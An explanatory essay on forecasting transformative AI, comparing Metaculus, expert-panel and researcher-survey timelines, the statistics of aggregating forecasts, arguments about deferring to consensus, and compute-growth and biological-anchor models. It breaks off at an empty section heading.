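# Why a forecaster might expect transformative AI much sooner than the consensus, and what evidence would support it

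## What an AI timeline forecast says, and where the consensus stands

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. No one knows whether or when it will be built, but researchers have tried to estimate the date since at least 2016. These estimates are called timelines. The widely quoted ones come from online forecasting platforms, standing panels of experts and "superforecasters" (people with top records on scored forecasting questions, mostly geopolitical ones), and surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. People loosely call these estimates the consensus, though they vary widely.

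In October 2026, the median forecast for a "first general AI system" on Metaculus, the best-known platform in this field, was November 2030. That spring, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had answered 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual label for a system that matches people across most intellectual work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports medians of 2047 and 2116 from a single survey of researchers, depending on how the question was worded. A good part of this spread comes from differences in the event respondents were asked to date, so a forecaster who thinks all of these dates are too late first has to work out how much of the spread reflects disagreement about AI.

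### Medians, modes and early tails

An AI timeline forecast assigns probabilities to possible arrival dates for transformative AI, including some probability that it never arrives. The year people quote is nearly always the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The mode is the single most likely year. The early tail is the probability of arrival within the next few years, and anyone who has to prepare needs it more than the median or the mode.

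The probability distribution usually stretches further after the median than before it, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but has no latest possible date. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability for the first general AI system before 26 March 2028, half before 8 November 2030 and three quarters before October 2036. The second quarter of the probability therefore covers about 31 months, and the third about 71. An early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows 1.7% of the probability beyond the end of 2199. An average date would depend heavily on where in the following centuries that 1.7% fell, which is a good reason to quote medians.

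Two forecasters can agree on the chance of transformative AI by 2030 and still give medians a decade apart. At the end of 2026, two hypothetical forecasters each assign 5% to every year from 2027 to 2030, or 20% in total. For each later year that begins without the milestone, the first expects an 8% chance of arrival and the second only 3%. The first therefore reaches even odds in 2036 and the second in 2046. Their medians differ because they disagree about how long the wait becomes if the present run of progress stops short. The first forecaster has the earlier median but the later mode, since the most likely single year is 2031, at 6.4%, while the second's most likely years are 2027 to 2030, tied at 5% each.

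The difference between two median dates also need not equal the median gap between the events. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reports that the medians for Metaculus's weaker and stronger milestones were about 57 months apart, while forecasters on a third question, which asks for the gap itself, expected only about 26 months. In October 2026 the same comparison gave 38 months against 28. Some of the discrepancy may be sloppiness. Only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, against 1,800 or more on each of the others, and its definition of the weaker milestone is unclear. But perfectly consistent forecasters could produce the same pattern. Suppose the weaker and stronger systems are equally likely to arrive in years 1 and 2, years 2 and 10, or years 9 and 11. The median arrival dates are year 2 and year 10, eight years apart, but the gaps are one, eight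 and two years, so the median gap is two years.

### What has to arrive

People use the word "timeline" for very different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, the point when humans no longer take part in AI research, and human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts the events into three stages, which are technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. Transformative AI belongs by definition to the last stage, but nearly all the consensus figures are dates for technical capability.

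The lowest bar in common use is Metaculus's "weakly general AI system". *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the criteria. One system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
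- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The training-data rule and the Atari game can delay the date for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT papers, and few developers have a commercial reason to train a model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus originally titled this question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so older citations of "the Metaculus AGI date" may refer to what is now the weak milestone.

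The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder to meet. Judges get two hours, may send images and audio, and are told to try to identify the machine. The system must also score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a broad question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS on the first attempt. Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4. This is the only physical requirement, and the date may well depend on it.

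The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by how well AI could replace human workers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. These definitions avoid the oddities of a fixed list of tests, but an outsider cannot easily check whether a company has reached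 a milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about AGI, which it defines with similar breadth to TED-AI but a somewhat lower standard of skill. The definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone more strictly, as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

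The two most demanding milestones come from the surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines outperform humans at every task, and full automation of labour is reached when every occupation could be fully automated.

These milestones are only roughly ordered from weak to strong, since a SAR needs no hands and could appear before any machine assembles the Ferrari. None of them is transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on society. The closest thing to a consensus figure for transformative AI comes from another question to the Forecasting Research Institute panel, about where AI will rank on a ten-level scale of technological impact devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank at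 level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will rank at level 10. If a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution belongs at about level 9, the experts' combined chance of transformative AI by 2040 is around a third.

### The current figures

| Forecast and milestone | Date asked | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI system | values of 26 October 2026 | about 1,800 | median 3 September 2027 (quartiles 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029) |
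| Metaculus: first general AI system | values of 26 October 2026 | about 1,900 | median 8 November 2030 (quartiles 26 March 2028 and October 2036) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI, experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | at least 264, with the superforecasters | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI, superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | counted in the row above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
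| Grace and colleagues: machines better at every task | October 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues: every occupation fully automatable | October 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

The researchers' answers are the oldest in the table. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, collected them three years before the date of the Metaculus values.

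The Metaculus forecasts move a good deal. The median for the general system rose from April 2030 in early 2025 to June 2033 at the end of October 2025, then fell to October 2032 in July 2026 and November 2030 three months later. For the weaker milestone, the page for Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 17 October 2027 a year ago. The median was August 2028 in July 2026 and is now September 2027, close to that earlier date. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that an aggregate can shift because different people are forecasting, even if nobody changes their mind. The general question has gone from 1,499 forecasters in early 2025 to about 1,900.

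The weak question's forecast in the table calls for particular caution because its lower quartile, 23 September 2026, had already passed when the community's distribution showed it. That part of the distribution is therefore not a prediction about the future. Either many forecasters had not updated their entries, or they believed that some system had already met the criteria and were waiting for Metaculus to agree.

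All of these figures also predate 5 November 2026, when METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, but that the report still became the most influential reason why people who worry about AI takeover shifted sharply towards earlier dates. The forecasts made since then come from individuals and small groups. Mowshowitz, for instance, puts a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which moves his median from about 2028 to an earlier date. These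 forecasters follow the field closely and speak up when they change their minds, so their views are a poor guide to what a panel of several hundred would now predict. It would still be surprising if the panels' forecasts had not moved at all, especially as *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that most of these groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

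### The condition behind "2050"

The expert panel's 2050 is easy to misread as "even odds by 2050". It is a conditional median: the panellists first gave the probability of arrival before 2100, and then a date on the assumption that arrival happens in that period. The unconditional probability by any year is the product of the two:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given arrival before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

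The quartiles convert in the same way, to 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This requires a conditional probability of 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, halfway between the conditional median and the upper quartile. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 2057. The headline year of 2050 is therefore about seven years too early for comparison with an unconditional forecast.

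The multiplication is only approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians over many people, and the median panellist on one question may not be the median panellist on the other. For example, a panel of three might give probabilities of 50%, 80% and 95% for arrival before 2100, and conditional probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% for arrival by 2050. The medians are then 80% and 50%, as in the real panel. If the first and second answers are paired as 50% with 50%, 80% with 20%, and 95% with 90%, the panellists' overall probabilities of arrival by 2050 are 25%, 16% and about 86%, so the median is 25%. If the same answers are paired as 50% with 20%, 80% with 90%, and 95% with 50%, the median is about 48%. We would need the real panel's individual answers to know which result is closer, and 40% is a reasonable estimate until we have them.

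The event the panellists had to forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. That agreement could come some time after AGI is built, or before it if the panellists are too easily convinced. Questions of this form are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first write-up of the panel, because of an error about a question that asked people to predict a later judgement.

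### How much of the disagreement is real

The largest gap in the table is between two questions in one survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers from the same pool, in the same month, when machines would outperform people in every possible task and when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide, but the medians are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to deployment, arguing that full automation of labour needs economic adoption as well as capability. Many respondents may have read the question that way, but "fully automatable" describes what machines could do, so adoption should not strictly affect the answer. The more natural conclusion is that people think of different things when they hear "task" and "occupation", and that few of them compared the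 two answers. At the 10% level the answers are only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037, so the wording mostly affects the later part of the distribution, where respondents have the least evidence.

Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of the question can shift estimates by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the best-known change in these surveys, when the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Framing probably didn't cause that change, since AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical. But a ten-year difference between two separately designed surveys proves little, because framing alone could produce it.

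Forecasts that use the same term can also refer to different milestones. Participants in a forecasting exercise in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for "HLMI", while the researchers' median was 2047. The project defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work, and its respondents chose to take part in an AI forecasting survey. The 17-year gap therefore reflects differences in both the definition and the people surveyed.

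Forecasts that give the same date can also disagree once their milestones and conditions are matched. The researchers give 2047 for AI that can do every possible task, assuming only that science continues undisrupted. The superforecasters also give 2047 for AGI, but their milestone covers only non-physical work, and their date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the superforecasters expect their easier milestone later than the researchers expect the harder one.

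Much of the gap between Metaculus and the expert panel also comes from defining the milestone differently. Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance that a system will pass a set of examinations and build a model car by October 2036. The experts give about a 20% chance that, by 2039, a system will outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation at a tolerable price. One person could consistently hold both views if they expected AI to take a long time to get from passing tests to doing jobs.

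Forecasters still disagree widely. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's experts gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2039, although TED-AI is, if anything, harder to achieve than AGI as the panel defined it. The panel answered half a year earlier, before the METR report, and its question adds a limit on cost and a vote. Those differences might explain a gap of a few years and some percentage points, but hardly a probability around twice as high for a date more than a decade earlier. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

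## The case for staying near the consensus

When forecasters disagree this widely, most of them must be wrong, and none can be sure of being right. The cautious response is to stay close to the average forecast unless there is a specific reason to move away from it. The case for this draws on the arithmetic of averages, the poor record of individual predictions about AI, and a philosophical argument about disagreement between equally qualified people.

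### What averaging removes

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and five forecasters guess 2028, 2035, 2041, 2046 and 2055. They miss by 7.8 years on average, but the mean of their guesses is 2041, one year off, because the early and late errors mostly cancel. Suppose instead that all five had read the same mistaken report and guessed ten years later because of it. Their average miss grows to 11.8 years, and the mean, now 2051, is off by 11. Averaging still cancels most of their individual errors, but it can't remove the ten-year error they share.

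Adding forecasters does not solve this problem. If each person's error has standard deviation σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then the error in the average of n people has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 15 years and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces it only to 8.3 years, and adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below 8.2. At that correlation, the roughly 1,900 people behind Metaculus's forecast for a general AI system give an average about as precise as that of three independent forecasters. The true correlation is hard to measure for an event that has not happened, but it is probably well above zero. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social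 networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

Shared errors are still a weaker argument for departing from the consensus than they appear. The squared error of an average always equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their guesses, so the average does at least as well on this measure as a member picked at random. In the example with the mistaken report, the average has a squared error of 121, while the members' mean squared error is 206. The forecasters who guessed 2038 and 2045 beat the average, but nobody in 2026 could have identified them from the five dates alone.

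### Metaculus's record by length of forecast

Metaculus measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The platform's track-record page gave these averages for its community forecast in about 2023:

| Time before the question resolved | Questions | Mean Brier score |
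|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 |

The Metaculus community clearly beat guessing on questions up to three years out. The three-year score is better than the one-year score, probably because events in long-running questions tend to happen less often, which makes a low score easier to get. The five-year score is worse than a coin flip, but one confident miss (95% on something that didn't happen) would add 0.11 to an average over eight questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis of data from March 2023, therefore warns that the platform has no track record on long-range questions. It also gives a score of 0.237 on AI questions, though Metaculus disputes that its AI forecasts are close to chance.

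This is good evidence for deferring to Metaculus about next year, and almost no evidence either way about 2040.

### The record of premature predictions

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass his test 30% of the time. Armstrong recounted in a talk that participants in the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, expected a few months' work to produce something close to AGI. Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential.

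*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known systematic study of this record. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, reduced each to a single year (the midpoint, if the predictor gave a range), and calculated how many years ahead it was. Among the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes the predictor's work seem relevant, with little risk of embarrassment during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering among experts weak evidence for this explanation. They found no support for a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of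 that point.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was flawed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had almost certainly mistaken a spreadsheet column about how each prediction was reached for one about who made it. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. The predictions still clustered after the correction. In Armstrong's recount, which appears in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 36% of all predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers, though Armstrong called these data "incredibly sparse". The predictions may also not be independent. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to* suggested that many of the predictors drew on the same reading without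 citing it.

People often use the clustering to dismiss short timelines, but it applies at least as well to the consensus. The surveyed researchers' 2047 and the expert panel's 2050 were both 24 years ahead when they gave them. If people tend to say "about 20 years" regardless of the evidence, these medians deserve less trust too. (The 2022 survey gave 2060, so the habit is hardly universal.)

The failed predictions are also less informative than they seem, because the list of them would look much the same a year before human-level AI arrives as a century before. They do show that confident individuals often name dates that are too early, and aggregate forecasts have an advantage here. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of forecasting, reports that surveys gave dates zero to 23 years later than public statements by similar people, since few people write books to say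 that AI is far off. In a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, most computer scientists apparently expected human-level AI to come after 2014, and they were right, unlike the well-known optimists.

Other hard technical goals give a rougher base rate. In a 2022 forum exchange, one participant used a "very sketchy" list of when people had solved grand technical challenges to estimate a median of about 35 years, or 2057, before allowing for the speed of recent progress. If the list left out challenges that remain unsolved, that date is too early even as a base rate. If the yearly chance is constant, a 35-year median implies about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never yet happened, gives a ten-year chance of 12% (1 − 71/81) if each of the 70 years since Dartmouth counts as a failed attempt.

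Neither calculation takes into account what today's AI systems can do, so both are only starting points. How far a forecaster should move from them depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala observe that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", such as the release date of a video game, and bad at predicting insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who expects AGI soon therefore has to argue that most of the remaining work is grind.

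### When equals disagree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on. The result holds even if they never exchange their evidence. If Ann says 60% and Ben, having heard her, still says 20%, Ann learns that Ben probably has strong evidence for a lower figure. She revises her figure, Ben learns something from the size of her revision, and they continue until they agree.

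AI forecasters do not meet these conditions. They start with different views about how often technology departs from past trends, and nobody updates perfectly. A published median also shows very little about what each forecaster believes about the others. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. According to Sarma and colleagues, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion.

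There is another argument for moving towards one's peers that does not need a common prior:

1. Another forecaster has the same evidence as I do and is equally good at judging it.
2. We have reached different probabilities, so at least one of us has made a mistake.
3. Apart from the reasoning in dispute, I have no grounds for thinking that the mistake is theirs.
4. I should therefore give their conclusion as much weight as mine.

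Philosophers use the term conciliationism for the view that people should move toward the opinions of equally capable people who disagree with them. The view is persuasive when two friends, equally good at arithmetic, divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither should insist on their own figure before checking. Defenders of the opposing "steadfast" view reply that if one friend did the sum correctly, the bill still supports her answer, and the other's mistake is no reason to abandon it. But the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure, so neither can tell from their own confidence who is right.

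For AI timelines, the argument is weakest in its first two premises. Forecasters rarely have the same evidence, and they may not be equally good at judging it. The same evidence about an unprecedented event might also reasonably support more than one probability, in which case forecasters could disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should usually put the consensus of experts ahead of their own convictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, defended the opposite position in a book the same year. In the discussion under his own essay, Lewis argued that Yudkowsky's position requires both that experts' incentives are often bad enough for a careful outsider to outperform them and that the outsider can reliably tell when this is so. Lewis thought the record of Yudkowsky's circle gave these claims little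 support, with "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". That exception is awkward for anyone who cites Lewis in defence of the consensus on AI. But he also said that single cases prove little, and recognising early that AI would matter is different from knowing when it will arrive.

A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of the essay, asked what a modest person should do if experts in epistemology reject strong modesty. Deferring to them would mean giving up the rule of deference. A narrower version of modesty avoids much of this problem. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, argues only that modesty is permissible in some social settings, such as juries, where people with limited abilities work together. If 11 jurors err independently, their majority is right 75% of the time when each juror is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time when each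 is right 40% of the time. A forecasting panel resembles a jury in this respect, so the case for deferring to one depends on whether its typical member is right more often than not.

### Pressures towards early and late dates

Company leaders have an incentive to give early dates because, as Sarma and colleagues note, optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent. They add that people with a stake in AI companies might even try to move prices on thinly traded prediction markets. These incentives are a good reason to discount what a chief executive says while raising money, but a poor reason to discount a panel of several hundred people, few of whom are raising money. Social pressure probably affects more forecasts. Many full-time AI forecasters know one another and read the same scenarios, so ten early forecasts from that circle may reflect only two or three independent judgements.

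Deference can also distort the average it relies on. In an example from Lewis's essay, Adam gives a claim 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each start at 40%. After hearing Adam, Beatrice moves to 60%. The three original views average 53%, but averaging the views after Beatrice's change gives 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. In a longer chain, later forecasters may ignore their own evidence and copy the people before them, which economists call an information cascade.

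Another commenter on the essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one person at a time. The more each person relied on the running average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, yet individuals did best when the average counted for about 78% of their guess. The results are unpublished and depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why a rule that helps each forecaster can hurt the group. Lewis recommends that forecasters publish the probability their own evidence supports, so that others can average it, but act on a second probability that takes everyone else's views into account.

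Researchers also spread mistakes by copying earlier work. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues repeated Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expert and non-expert predictions look alike, ten years after Grace corrected it.

Other pressures favour late dates. Researchers who wrongly predict AGI within three years look credulous, while those who wrongly predict it for 2060 share their mistake with many respected colleagues. People also have little reason to update forecasts on distant questions, because a real-money bet ties up capital for decades and other platforms take just as long to give a score. If most news points towards faster progress, forecasts that nobody revises will give dates that are too late.

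It is hard to say which set of pressures is stronger. People who want to leave the consensus and people who disagree with them can always find a motive for the other side's view.

### Good reasons to depart

A forecaster can reasonably depart from an aggregate forecast if they have information that its contributors lacked, a model that predicts better than those contributors do, or evidence that the aggregate errs in a particular direction.

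Employees of AI laboratories are the forecasters most likely to have better information. Some of Anthropic's staff, for example, presumably know what the company redacted from the METR report. But outsiders already expect laboratories to have unreleased systems. If outsiders assume these systems are six months ahead of public models, an employee who sees a six-month lead has no reason to change the forecast date, while one who sees an 18-month lead could reasonably move it about a year earlier. Working at a laboratory doesn't make the employee better at predicting what will follow those systems. Employees are also poorly placed to diagnose bias in others, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take such jobs, and their colleagues and shares may reinforce the belief.

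An outside modeller works from public data, so they must show that their model uses the data better than the expert panel does. This is possible in principle, as Armstrong and Sotala cite research in which simple formulas built from experts' own criteria often beat the experts' unaided judgement. They also recommend breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions, which give the modeller some feedback long before the forecast date. A forecaster can justify departing substantially from the consensus if the model has repeatedly beaten the panel on such predictions. But a model whose answer depends mainly on a quantity nobody can measure is closer to an opinion, and if the panellists have read it, their median forecast already partly reflects it.

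The modeller may also find a defect in the aggregate, but correcting it may not produce an earlier date. In October 2026, a quarter of Metaculus's probability for a weakly general AI system was on dates that had already passed. If that quarter only reflects old entries, we can remove it and rescale the rest. The median then moves about 13 months later, to about October 2028, which is halfway between the published median and the upper quartile.

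A reader amazed by a new product they have just tried has much less to go on. They have an impression rather than a model, and millions of other people can try the product too. They would need separate evidence that the experts are too conservative to see what is happening. According to a review of Nathan Ballantyne's work in The Philosopher, a habit of seeing others as biased may just as easily come from discounting one's own biases. The reader can fairly allow for the age of a forecast, since researchers who answered in 2023 could not have known about a product released in 2026. Metaculus forecasters can often take a new release into account, and Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets tend to move quickly after major releases. If the Metaculus median barely moves after the launch, the reader probably should not change their own forecast much either.

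## The case for shorter timelines from growth in computing power

A forecaster who wants a model to set against the expert panel can start from the amount of arithmetic that developers use to train AI systems. Researchers call this amount training compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems become more capable as effective compute rises. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year, so developers can raise it with more chips or with methods that get more out of each chip.
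2. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year or faster.
3. The amount needed for transformative AI may lie within the range that developers will cross before this growth slows.

Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a study of how transformative AI could arrive by 2035, sorts the objections into two classes: either something other than compute will hold back progress, or compute will not grow fast enough. The third premise is the hardest to check, because nobody has built transformative AI and measured what it took.

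The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from "scaling laws", which researchers had published by 2020. These laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall at a steady, predictable rate as training compute grows. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an OpenAI coding model that solved progressively harder problems as its developers raised its training compute 100,000-fold. But scaling laws predict only errors on text, so a forecaster still has to guess which abilities a model will have at a given error rate.

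### Where the growth comes from

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most widely used figures. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured fivefold. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

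The length of frontier training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year. But Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. A threefold gain means developers need a third of the compute to reach the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites gains of twofold to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates between about threefold and fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates sixfold, with a range from no gain to 50-fold, by comparing models' training compute with capability scores combined from many benchmarks. The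 Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the least compute needed to match a capability level that other models may already have reached. This is a good measure of how quickly followers can catch up, but progress at the frontier may differ. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found estimates in the literature ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

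Efficiency gains depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a series of improvements on small models and found a combined gain of only 7.9-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer gives a 352-fold gain, which is 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady annual improvement may therefore come from one invention that became more useful as models grew. If training compute grows more slowly, efficiency probably will too, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will underestimate the slowdown.

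### Fifty thousand times in four years

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold (15⁴) over four years. In the table, training compute always grows fivefold a year, and only the efficiency estimate varies.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over four years | Time to grow 50,000-fold |
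|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 10,000x | 4.7 years |
| 3x | 15x | about 50,000x | 4.0 years |
| 6x | 30x | 810,000x | 3.2 years |
| 9x | 45x | about 4,100,000x | 2.8 years |

Raising the efficiency estimate from threefold to sixfold a year multiplies the four-year total by 16, but it shortens the wait for any given increase by only about a fifth. For a 50,000-fold increase, that is ten months. As long as growth continues, the disagreement over efficiency therefore matters less for timelines than the range of estimates suggests.

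80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grew about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs in 2019, and GPT-4, which outscored most high-school students on college entrance exams in 2023. At 15-fold growth a year, developers would achieve another increase of that size in about four years and eight months. The best-known attempt to work out whether that would be enough for transformative AI drew on biology.

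### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, using biology as a guide. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently. The highest was all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Other anchors, mostly in between, assumed neural networks of roughly brain-like size and varied the length of the tasks used to train them.
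2. Weight the anchors and combine them into one probability distribution over the compute required.
3. Forecast the effective compute that a leading developer could afford each year, from spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency.
4. Read off the probability of arrival by each year:

P(arrival by year t) = P(compute required ≤ effective compute available in year t)

Cotra's median was about 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, accepted most of this structure but changed the distribution over the compute required. In 2021 he asked what researchers could build with the methods of 2020 and about a trillion times as much compute as the largest models at the time used. Cotra's distribution gave roughly even odds that this would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo thought it very likely would be, so he moved much of the probability to lower requirements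 and got a much earlier date. Cutting the requirement by a factor of 1,000 brings the date forward by about two and a half years if compute grows 15-fold a year, and by more than six years if it grows threefold.

Kokotajlo's change was a judgement about what enormous models could do, and no measurement available in 2021 could have shown whether it was right. Developers have since used more computation in training than the lowest anchor. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the raw figure for a human childhood. Grok 4 did not transform society, so the raw figure was too low, but we can infer little from this about the higher anchors.

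Later models still compare the compute available with the compute required, but they no longer use biology to estimate the requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, but it uses scaling laws to bound the compute required. It assumes that an AI model could do an expert's written work if a judge could not tell its output from the expert's over a long enough text. Most recent forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, rely instead on trends in measured performance and on models of automated AI research.

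### Limited room to grow

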